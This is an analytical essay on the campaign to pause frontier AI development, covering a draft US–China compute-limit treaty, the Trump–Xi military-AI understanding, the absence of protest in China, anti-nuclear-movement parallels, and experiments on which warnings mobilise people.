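The limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need approval, and American and Chinese inspectors would monitor the training. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, as would more than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10^25 operations, so the ban would begin at less than a tenth of that amount. Companies could keep running their existing models.

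So that compliance can be checked, each country would move every cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory might spend. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. At half that speed, a training run on a hidden cluster of sixteen would pass the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but would take about four years to reach the banned level. Anyone trying to reach it sooner in secret would have to link many small clusters, so the draft restricts research into training models across scattered chips.

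Inspectors could visit sites at short notice, whistleblowers would have protected channels, and each country's intelligence services would keep watching the other country. A joint technical body would run the system and could adjust the thresholds.

The rules on research look harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for inspectors to interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) studies how such checks could work but leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. AI is also taking over much of the relevant work. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code. Inspectors could not usefully interview Claude about a secret programme, though they could find the chips it runs on.

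A country accused of cheating would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the accusation was confirmed, the country might have to accept more monitoring or give up hardware. Members could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force against the facility concerned.

The treaty's enforcement is weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The council that would confirm a violation consists at first of these two and decides unanimously, so either could presumably block a finding against itself. Neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres, because both have nuclear weapons, so each could punish the other mainly with sanctions or by resuming its own training. Between them, the treaty would work much like Trazzi's conditional pause with inspectors added. That could be enough if both thought that winning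 the race would endanger them as well, but probably not if either thought that a secret head start would bring lasting victory.

A US–China treaty would put more credible pressure on countries that refuse to join. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require members to deny those countries AI chips and the equipment for making them. Persuasion and sanctions would come next, and force would remain possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries paused without global enforcement. MIRI compares its draft to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons,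 while MIRI's draft would not allow any country to have superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to adopt the draft, and that the United States would give up its lead in AI by doing so. In the payoff table, the leader would score lower for pausing than its rival would, so Washington would need more persuading than Beijing. They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They imagine a halt lasting decades and leave the exact conditions for ending it open to debate.

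MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up a hotline between officials, warn each other of large training runs and jointly test inspection methods. They would negotiate binding limits only after these steps.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

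The two presidents did discuss AI. The day after the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

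China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a broader and vaguer account. As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), it reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. At the summit itself, however, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions as opposites.

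Trump may have meant that he would accept a deal with China but not global rules. Even so, the marchers had asked for a treaty to stop both countries from building superintelligence, and the agreement was only a spoken understanding about the use of AI in war. A country could keep a human in charge of every missile and still train the largest model ever made. The agreement may not achieve much even in limiting the military use of AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendation.

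There is also little reason to credit the marches with the agreement. Xi and Joe Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, well before Trazzi organised any protests. No report of the Shenzhen talks mentions the protests. The agreement somewhat resembles the joint promise that MIRI proposes as a first step, but MIRI intends its promise to lead to limits on training. Bessent told CNBC that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead.

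The US Commerce Department took the same line on 16 November, two days after the marches, when it further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent added that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, and guessed that China was many years behind. MIRI's plan relies on most AI chips coming from a handful of companies that inspectors can monitor. The more chips China makes itself, the more inspectors would have to work in Chinese factories, with Beijing's permission.

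## Protest and AI development in China

Any treaty would need China's signature, so protesters have a reason to take their demands to the Chinese government as well as their own, but they have made little attempt to do so. Pause IA and Stop the AI Race called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026, the day of the San Francisco march for a treaty, from the American embassy to the Chinese one. The timetable in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA* allowed twenty minutes for a rally near the Chinese embassy before the marchers went on to the Trocadéro. Clubic's *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* described the same route eight days beforehand and added that volunteers in Marseille would hand out leaflets outside the American consulate, but it mentioned no plans for the Chinese consulate there.

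The march went ahead, but the report in La Nación doesn't mention the Chinese embassy. Eight searches in English and French for protests over AI risk at Chinese embassies and consulates found only this one. A single search for protests at the offices of DeepSeek, the company whose R1 model shook financial markets in January 2025, found none, which is too little evidence to show that nobody has protested at a Chinese developer. None of the searches were in Chinese or covered protests against foreign customers of Chinese companies.

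Protesters do have some targets outside China. ByteDance, which makes TikTok and the video generator Seedance, has large offices in California and London. Putting pressure on Chinese companies through their customers is harder, because the companies publish many of their models for anyone to download, as Hajdari (2026) explains in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*. A business that runs a downloaded model may pay the developer nothing, so boycotting that business would cost the developer little.

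Film studios have put more pressure on ByteDance than protesters have. After the company released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in early 2026, a fake video of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise spread online, and Disney and the Motion Picture Association accused ByteDance of copyright infringement. ByteDance soon announced that it would temporarily restrict videos of real people, according to The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* (2026). It made no promises about training its next model. The Times article doesn't give the company's reasons for the restriction, but the timing suggests that a Chinese developer with business abroad may change a product in response to foreign legal pressure.

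### Why China has no movement

China has no organised movement to stop the development of frontier models. Yaqiu Wang (2026) blames the state for this absence in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*. Since Xi Jinping came to power in 2012, the government has crushed independent charities, imprisoned human rights lawyers and silenced labour activists. In other countries, such groups turn private worry into public pressure. China also has no independent trade unions, and unions are among the loudest critics of AI in the West.

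Individual critics also face risks. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticised facial recognition in the city's subway in 2019 and later warned that a proposed national cyber-identity system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted posts from Lao's account and suspended it. In Shanghai in 2023, police questioned a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for Halloween, and the public never learned what happened to him.

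Some products that protesters would object to also make protest harder. Kris Li, in an essay on Harvard Kennedy School's website, reports that the state-owned company GoLaxy launched a "social listening" system with DeepSeek in February 2025, and that police in part of Inner Mongolia have adapted DeepSeek's model for their work. Li fears that such tools will let officials find labour activists more precisely. To start a movement, people have to find one another and talk, and they now do much of that on platforms the state watches.

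The government has also made AI a national project. Its AI+ plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A Chinese protester who wanted DeepSeek to stop developing AI would therefore be opposing the state's plan as well as a company. Founders of AI companies are also careful not to seem independent of the state. When Meta tried to buy the Chinese AI company Manus, the authorities barred Manus's executives from leaving the country and eventually blocked the sale.

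Chinese AI executives are cautious in public and make far fewer alarming predictions than their American counterparts, which probably affects what the Chinese public fears. American executives talk about ending work or remaking civilisation, and some have warned that their own products could be catastrophic. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek rarely gives interviews. Wang Xingxing, who runs the robot maker Unitree, says in interviews that he builds humanoid robots to make money.

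Finally, many Chinese people seem to like AI. In a KPMG survey of 47 countries, 69% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States. The New York Times offers several explanations. Most leading Chinese models are free, and companies have built them into apps that people already use to choose restaurants or avoid hospital queues. Bai Guo, who studies the digital economy at a Shanghai business school, said that dangers such as unemployment still feel remote. Some parents let their children use AI toys because they trust the government to keep harmful ones off the market. Older people have also seen technology greatly improve their lives. The writer Afra Wang's grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock, now lives in a flat that delivery drones fly over.

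### Control or consent?

Wang argues that the lack of protest in China reflects control rather than consent, and that nobody should take the public's acceptance of AI at face value. Censorship could produce a figure like 69% by making respondents hide their views, or by keeping them from hearing the case against AI, so that they sincerely approve of it.

*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) measured how many people in China hide their opposition to the Communist Party, a more dangerous subject than AI. About 90% of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly. List experiments, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with but not which ones, put support at only 50% to 70%. This implies that at least two-thirds of the people who did not support the Party claimed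 to support it when asked directly.

If doubters about AI hid their views at that rate, the KPMG figure would be worthless. Let *t* be the share of people who think the benefits outweigh the risks, and *h* the share of everyone else who pretend to think so. The reported share is then *t* + *h*(1 − *t*). If *h* is a quarter, a reported 69% means that 59% hold the view. If *h* is a half, the true figure is 38%, close to the American one. So concealment could explain the whole gap between the two countries only if more than half of the doubters lied to the pollsters. That seems unlikely for a question about a technology, since people in China complain openly about losing their jobs to it, and nearly a third of respondents declined to give the approved answer.

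Sincere approval based on censored news is a more serious problem. Censors have removed posts about driverless car crashes and articles warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon concealed the death rate is sincere, but has not given informed consent. Promising survey respondents anonymity cannot correct for censored information.

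Comparisons with other countries suggest that state control is not the only reason for the scarcity of protest against AI in China. KPMG also found that people in emerging economies such as India and Nigeria trusted AI more than people in rich countries did, even though India has independent unions, opposition parties and a combative press. PauseAI's published lists of national groups include none in Asia, although people in Japan and Taiwan can organise freely. If China relaxed its controls, it would probably soon have independent unions and privacy campaigns that objected to some uses of AI. A movement to pause frontier models is much less certain, since several of China's freer neighbours have none.

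Censors also do not seem to forbid discussion of extinction. Prominent Chinese scientists discuss it in Chinese before Chinese audiences, and Xi himself has told Party leaders that AI must not "spiral out of control". Wang's argument is therefore most convincing for surveillance and labour, where the state punishes people for saying what many others plausibly think. State control is enough to prevent a movement against frontier development, but nobody knows how many people would join one without that control. Wang concludes only that the calm is not *simply* the result of enthusiasm, which is a more careful claim than the slogan.

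### Taxis, jobs and cameras

People in China have complained about AI. Driverless taxis operate in more than a dozen cities, and human drivers worry about their livelihoods. State media have compared these worries to those of the Luddites. A Chinese feminist group found tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes posted openly on social media, and tried and failed to have the images taken down. Feng Ji, who founded a leading video game company, warned that Seedance would present "unprecedented challenges" for copyright law.

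Donoghue (2025), in *AI Regulation, Development, and Governance*, describes several large protest movements against facial recognition and against the algorithms that assign and time the work of drivers and couriers. Much of what Donoghue describes takes place in social media campaigns and courtrooms. Drivers and couriers have also protested over working conditions in many parts of the country. None of this requires a lasting independent organisation, so it is compatible with Wang's finding that such organisations are missing.

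Some complainants have got results. Since June 2025, China has barred businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method works as well. A Chinese court has ruled that a company broke the law by dismissing a worker on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. The case was widely discussed as an example of how to balance innovation with protecting workers. In January 2026, the state news agency announced that the government would publish a plan to deal with AI's effect on employment.

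Complaints about companies seem to get further than complaints about the state. Officials restricted how businesses may use facial recognition, but they silenced Lao, who had criticised the state's own surveillance. A worker who sues an employer is asking a court to apply the law, but anyone campaigning to halt frontier AI training would be asking the Party to change its policy, because the government regards leadership in AI as its own goal.

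These disputes also have little to do with catastrophic risk. The dismissed worker won protection against one employer's decision, and his employer could still use the AI. Taxi drivers would be satisfied if cities limited driverless cars, and couriers want an algorithm that gives them time to stop at red lights. China could grant all of this and still train more powerful models. The same is true of many complaints in the West, but there PauseAI can march beside people with other grievances and try to recruit them, while China has no such group.

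### Scientists, institutes and official talks

Concern about catastrophic risk reaches Chinese leaders mainly through scientists. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, so the protesters' original demand had a supporter near the top of Chinese AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces Huang's interest in the subject to 2015, when he wrote about a "superbrain" that might surpass humanity.

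Huang's later remarks would disappoint a protester. In a 2025 interview he argued against slowing progress, saying that one should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. He also credited the letter with delaying GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. His laboratory has produced little safety research. By contrast, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and ability should improve at the same rate. His laboratory has carried out much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities.

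Logogram argues that most such statements come from Chinese-language speeches that nobody promoted abroad, so they would be a poor way to lull foreigners, which outsiders sometimes suspect is their purpose. Chinese experts avoid contradicting the Party but have considerable freedom where its leaders have not yet settled on a policy, so their warnings are fairly good evidence of what they believe. They could fall silent, however, if Xi decided that such talk was harming the industry.

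A few people in China have given warnings as strong as any Western protester's. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that there would be a risk of AI "causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and the long term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar warnings. MIRI needs China's cooperation for its draft treaty, so it has an interest in finding hopeful signs, but Zeng's warning was public and unambiguous.

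In February 2025 some of these experts gained an official platform, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews to explain how the association came about. A small group of scientists had been worried since the late 2010s, and they gained standing at home when foreigners invited them to sign a statement on extinction risk and to attend the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. PauseAI protested outside that summit, but as far as Singer and colleagues can tell, AI safety became respectable in Beijing because of the contacts inside.

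CnAISDA mostly represents China in talks with other countries. Unlike its British and American counterparts, it does not test frontier models itself, although some of its member institutions do. It also cannot impose requirements on Chinese companies. Singer and colleagues think, based on a speech by Xi, that CnAISDA's experts may be influencing the leadership. They also think the Party supports CnAISDA largely to get a place in international discussions.

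Unofficial talks are another channel. In April 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, spent six days meeting counterparts in Shanghai and Beijing. Its paper *Ahead of Beijing* concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue. Trump visited China the following month, and the two governments agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails". The White House had already put AI on the agenda, so the think tank's visit deserves little of the credit.

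All this activity has changed what Chinese leaders say and which meetings their officials attend. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and co-sponsored a UN resolution on AI safety. In July 2026 Xi launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose 29 founding members do not include any major Western democracy. But nobody has reported a Chinese limit on training. Hajdari found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Industry observers said the same of Chinese companies, many of which lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw ability.

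The word "safety" is also ambiguous, because Beijing counts the security of the regime as part of AI safety. Chinese developers have to pass a government review before they release a model, which is more than American law requires, but reviewers also look for political content. An American negotiator who asks for stricter safety reviews could therefore end up endorsing stricter censorship. Still, the review lets the government hold back a model, and the Manus case shows how quickly it can stop a company.

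### What happened to the anti-nuclear movement

Western protesters faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when millions marched against nuclear weapons but their governments owned only some of them. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and no free press, and its official Peace Committee organised huge rallies against American missiles but none against Soviet ones.

China is unlikely to tolerate a group that asks its leading AI companies to stop work, given how the Soviet Union treated a milder one. In June 1982 eleven people in Moscow tried to start an independent movement, the Group to Establish Trust between the USSR and the USA. They blamed neither side and asked only that ordinary people in both countries join the conversation about disarmament. *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (Wittner 2003) describes how the authorities confined one founder, the artist Sergei Batovrin, in a psychiatric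 hospital and forcibly drugged him. They sent another member, Oleg Radzinsky, to a labour camp and then into internal exile. Western peace groups protested on the members' behalf, and some visited them in Moscow. The Trust Group survived for several years but never became a mass movement.

Scientists and doctors got much closer to Soviet leaders. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1980 with his Soviet colleague Evgeny Chazov, who was Leonid Brezhnev's doctor. The physicist Evgeny Velikhov advised Mikhail Gorbachev and knew American arms control experts well. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts helped persuade Gorbachev to stop nuclear testing in August 1985. The halt lasted about eighteen months, although the United States went on testing.

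American officials dismissed the halt as propaganda, and that may have been part of the motive. But Velikhov also made an arrangement with an American environmental group, and in July 1986 Soviet officials let American seismologists set up instruments near their main test site in Kazakhstan. This is harder to explain as propaganda, because a government interested only in publicity would hardly have needed to let foreigners measure its secret test site.

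Historians still disagree about how much any of this mattered. Wittner gives much of the credit for the disarmament of the late 1980s to the movement as a whole, including the marches. Evangelista focuses more on the experts and how they got access. Others think that American military spending or the failing Soviet economy forced Gorbachev to make concessions, or that he would have chosen disarmament without foreign advice. A weak economy explains why he wanted to spend less on weapons, but not why he began by halting tests unilaterally or why he accepted foreign instruments. Evangelista's account explains those two choices better. The effect of the marches is harder to assess because they drew attention to the experts' cause, but no particular Soviet decision can be traced to them.

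Evangelista also noticed that a centralised state makes it hard for outsiders to reach anyone with power, but that once they persuade the leader, policy can change quickly. China has its own equivalents of Chazov and Velikhov in Xue Lan, who advises the cabinet, and Fu Ying, who served in the government. If Xi came to believe that superintelligence would threaten the Party's rule as well as everyone's lives, he could change policy without having to win over a legislature or defeat the companies in court.

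But Velikhov and his colleagues had a receptive leader in Gorbachev, who took office in 1985 looking for ways to cut military spending. Xi, in power since 2012, expects AI to make China richer and to relieve its shortage of young workers. People also use AI for everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant, while Soviet citizens had no such use for nuclear warheads. A halt to nuclear tests saved money and left the Soviet Union and the United States still able to destroy each other, whereas a pause in AI would give up growth and keep China behind the United States, at least for as long as both countries observed it.

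Compliance is also harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. Seismologists can detect a large underground nuclear explosion from another continent, but a training run produces no such signal, so inspectors would need access to chips and data centres. Researchers still disagree about the danger of superintelligence, whereas the effects of a nuclear weapon on a city were well known in 1985.

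### Does protest in democracies help China?

Critics of the protests against nuclear weapons said the protests helped Moscow, because demonstrators could weaken only governments that had to face elections. President Reagan suggested in 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating sincere supporters of a nuclear freeze. Critics of AI protest now make the same argument about China. They say that American developers have to deal with pickets, lawsuits and hostile voters while their Chinese rivals do not, so any slowdown that protesters achieve would help China.

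The small gap between the two countries makes the argument stronger. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as Hajdari reports it, put the best American model 39 rating points, or 2.7%, ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. By the usual formula for such ratings, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the American one about 56% of the time. American companies have released much stronger models since then, and chat ratings are a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks. But even on MIRI's estimate, China would catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone. The companies in the lead might then be less careful, if observers are right that many Chinese companies neglect safety training.

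So far, however, the protests have not slowed American developers enough to help their competitors, nor have they discouraged the US government from competing. In July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio instructed American diplomats to promote American AI abroad as the best available and to call building rival systems from scratch a waste of money. The critics are therefore describing the effects a one-sided campaign would have if it succeeded, and few of the groups are running one. Michaël Trazzi told the San Francisco crowd in November that he feared both American and Chinese companies, Enikos reported, and his July demands already covered China, according to Hindustan Times. Stop AI comes closest to running such a campaign, since it wants to win in the United States first.

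Protesters reply that most of the leading developers are American, so the most dangerous model is likely to come from a company they can picket. This is a good reason to protest in San Francisco, but it only partly answers the critics, since a halt there alone would delay the danger until China caught up. A government might gain a great deal by using the months of delay to negotiate, but if it just waited, it would later face the same danger with less influence over it. Anyone who fears a Chinese victory more than a loss of control over AI will consider the delay harmful however it is used.

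The protesters' better reply is that pressure at home can lead a government to seek an agreement. In November 1981, after enormous demonstrations in Western Europe, Reagan proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their land-based medium-range missiles. Wittner attributes the proposal largely to the protests. Many American officials expected Moscow to refuse, and at first it did. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty on almost exactly those terms. Under it the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, even though critics had accused the protesters of helping Moscow.

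Critics can answer that the protesters had tried to stop the deployment of the American missiles. They failed, and the missiles began to arrive in Europe in late 1983. Had the protesters succeeded, Washington would have had nothing to trade for the Soviet missiles. This objection has some merit, because although the demonstrations helped bring about the offer, it was the American missiles that gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept it.

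Much the same applies to AI. Wang points out that American negotiators face pressure from an open debate at home, while the Chinese government has a single position. If Beijing believes that American voters will force Washington to stop anyway, it can wait. If it believes that they will accept a pause only when China is bound too, American negotiators can truthfully say that they have no authority to offer less. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) that a negotiator can gain in this way from having a demanding public at home.

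The Chinese government says it wants to cooperate on AI safety, and Xi took that position in Shenzhen, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi may mean it, or he may hope that talk of cooperation will slow the Americans while China catches up. The US government could find out by proposing a limit on AI training, with inspectors checking compliance in both countries.

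## Which warnings about AI move people to act

A government is unlikely to propose such a limit unless many voters ask for it, and few of the people who worry about AI have asked. In Britain, 89% of people say it is important to regulate AI, and 84% worry that the government will put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. London's largest march against AI drew about 1,000 people. Britain has about 55 million adults, so that is roughly one marcher for every 50,000 people who think regulation is important.

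Every cause has more supporters in polls than at protests, because marching takes far more time than answering a pollster. Many people who want rules for AI also don't expect it to kill them. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, called the problem a "mobilization gap" in an appeal for research funding on Manifund.

Campaigners may be giving the wrong warning, but they may also lack the means to turn any warning into a movement. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, estimated that civic groups working on AI safety get less than 0.1% of the world's AI funding, and Waging Nonviolence (2025) argued that the cause had no leader comparable to Greta Thunberg. People who are frightened of AI but have never heard of a local group are unlikely to protest, whatever warning they hear.

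### An experiment with eleven warnings

In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial to test how much the message matters. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about the harms AI might do, and the researchers then measured how willing they were to act. The eleven arguments included environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. The researchers registered their plan in advance so that they could not switch to a more favourable analysis later. They also offered participants a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter signed it.

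Environmental harm scored 100 on the resulting index of willingness to act, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Job loss is the harm people most often mention unprompted, as Social Change Lab noted in its summary for Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), but environmental harm makes them more willing to act.

An index score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act, and it doesn't show how large the differences between arguments were. Suppose that zero on the index represents people who read no argument, and that 25% of them would act anyway. If the environmental argument raised this to 35% and the extinction argument raised it to 26.4%, their scores would be 100 and 14. The scores would be the same if the arguments raised it to only 26% and 25.14%, a difference too small for a campaign to notice. Social Change Lab's summary ranks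 the arguments but doesn't give the raw differences, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

The size of the groups also limits how precisely the arguments can be ranked. If each participant read one argument, about 300 people read each. With a quarter of them signing the petition, the signing rates for two equally good arguments could easily differ by up to seven percentage points by chance. The willingness scale may be more precise than a count of signatures, but I would not be surprised if arguments with similar scores changed places if the trial were repeated.

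Willingness to act was most closely linked to anger, not to fear or anxiety. People were also more willing to act when the harm was already happening or when they felt concern for others. However, the researchers could randomly assign arguments but not emotions, so people already inclined to act may have been angrier about what they read. In that case, making others angry would not lead them to act.

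Social Change Lab also has funders with an interest in the result. They include the Climate Emergency Fund, which has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Registering the plan limited how much this could affect the analysis, but the researchers still chose the arguments and how to word them.

### Why warnings of extinction might fail

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had already proposed three psychological barriers. People reminded of death cling to what they already believe and dismiss the warning. People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years, but a person who expects each year to add as much as the first will guess six times. Finally, nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and people engage most with what they can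 relate to their own lives.

The researchers then tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

A forced choice ranks one theme last even if all six would persuade people to act. The ranking also does not show that the three barriers caused it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys in which the public considers an AI catastrophe unlikely, so people may ignore the warning because they think it is false, rather than because they fear death.

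The difference matters to campaigners because better evidence can overcome disbelief but may do little against a reluctance to think about dying. Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026 was a rough test. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%. The jump in PauseAI's volunteers that week suggests that credible insiders can move at least some people to act by warning of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect a minority to respond, since they think those who already campaign on extinction are unusually able to face it.

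The anti-nuclear marches of the early 1980s are harder for Trippenbach and colleagues to explain, since nuclear weapons could also have killed everyone. They answer that people could imagine the danger because many remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is reasonable, but it implies that thoughts of death don't stop people from protesting when they can picture how the deaths would happen.

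Other experiments support this. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that stories with an identifiable victim raised more concern in a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. In Social Change Lab's trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Both studies measured concern rather than action, but they suggest that campaigners could keep their subject and explain it better.

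### The trouble with jobs

Jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British trial. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include an environmental message in the American test. Clearer Thinking, which studied sixteen worries about AI in the same month, also left out the environment, as well as the effects of data centres on local communities. It noted that both had become more prominent during its study.

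The studies also tested different responses. Americans chose between messages, whereas Social Change Lab measured what people were willing to do after reading. A person may find a message about jobs compelling and still do nothing. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw a political remedy, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

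Warnings about job losses may even discourage people from acting. *Perceiving AI as labor replacing reduces democratic legitimacy* (2026) reports experiments with 1,202 people in Britain and 1,200 in the United States. Participants who read that AI replaces labour were less willing to engage politically with its future than those who read that it creates work. The experiments don't compare jobs with other harms, so they can't show that jobs are the worst subject for a campaign. But campaigners who warn people that AI will take their jobs should probably also tell them what they can do about it.

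### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other harms?

Luccioni and LaCroix are among those who complain that talk of existential risk draws attention away from concrete harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this complaint in experiments where 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read different accounts of AI. Reading about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants still worried more about present problems such as bias and disinformation than about future disasters, according to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*.

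A person can evidently worry about both extinction and bias. Front pages and parliamentary timetables have less room, and an experiment on individual readers can't show whether extinction displaces other subjects there. The result is therefore evidence against critics' fear that the public will stop caring about bias, but it doesn't address the fear that ministers will stop spending time on it.

### The fight over data centres

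Opposition to data centres has grown far larger than the campaign for a pause. Dejan's *Invisible AI* reports figures from a project that tracks this opposition in the United States. The number of active groups rose from 396 to 833, in 49 states. Developers delayed or cancelled data centres worth $156 billion in 2025, and 75 more worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. According to the tracking project, activism is not the only cause. A developer can also run short of money or electricity.

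Data center projects are cancelled or delayed more often where residents oppose them. In working-class areas where residents fought a project, developers cancelled or delayed almost a third of proposals, compared with just over 5% in areas without notable opposition, according to TechRadar's *The working class are rallying to oppose data centers*. Part of that gap may exist because residents fight hardest against badly planned projects, which are more likely to fail anyway.

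Measured opposition to data centres depends on the question asked. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a survey by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises AI companies, in which a minority of respondents opposed data centres in general, though nearly half supported a temporary ban on construction. Few of the opponents lived near a data centre, and many of them seem to be expressing a wider anger about AI.

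The opposition has also spread beyond the United States. British activists began two days of protests against data centres on 27 February 2026, the day before the joint march in London (Jessop, 2026, *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres*). In Chile, a court ruled in 2024 that Google had not properly considered climate change when it assessed a planned data centre's effect on Santiago's water supply, and Google had to revise its plans.

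### Why a planning decision gives protesters a lever

In 2021 Meta proposed a data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The project needed the council's approval and some state-owned land, so residents knew whom to persuade and when the council would vote. The council approved the project that December. Opponents then helped an anti-data-centre party win a majority in local elections, and the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of the land. Meta abandoned the project in July 2022.

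Every step depended on someone in the Netherlands having the power to refuse. A company that trains a frontier model in an existing data centre abroad needs no permission from the protesters' council or parliament, and it might not announce the training until it is over. Even at home, there is usually no public hearing where people could object to a training run.

A small crowd also has more influence in a small place. Three hundred people are more than 1% of Zeewolde's population, enough to worry a councillor, but about 0.003% of London's. PauseAI's February marchers might have decided an election if they had all lived in one Dutch town.

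Governments can take away this means of influence. After objectors helped defeat an Apple data centre in Ireland in 2018, the government made large planning applications bypass local councils. The grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts, but that halt ended in December 2025. *Canary in the data mine* (Murphy and Brodie, 2026) puts data centres' share of Irish electricity use at 22% in 2024, despite years of activism.

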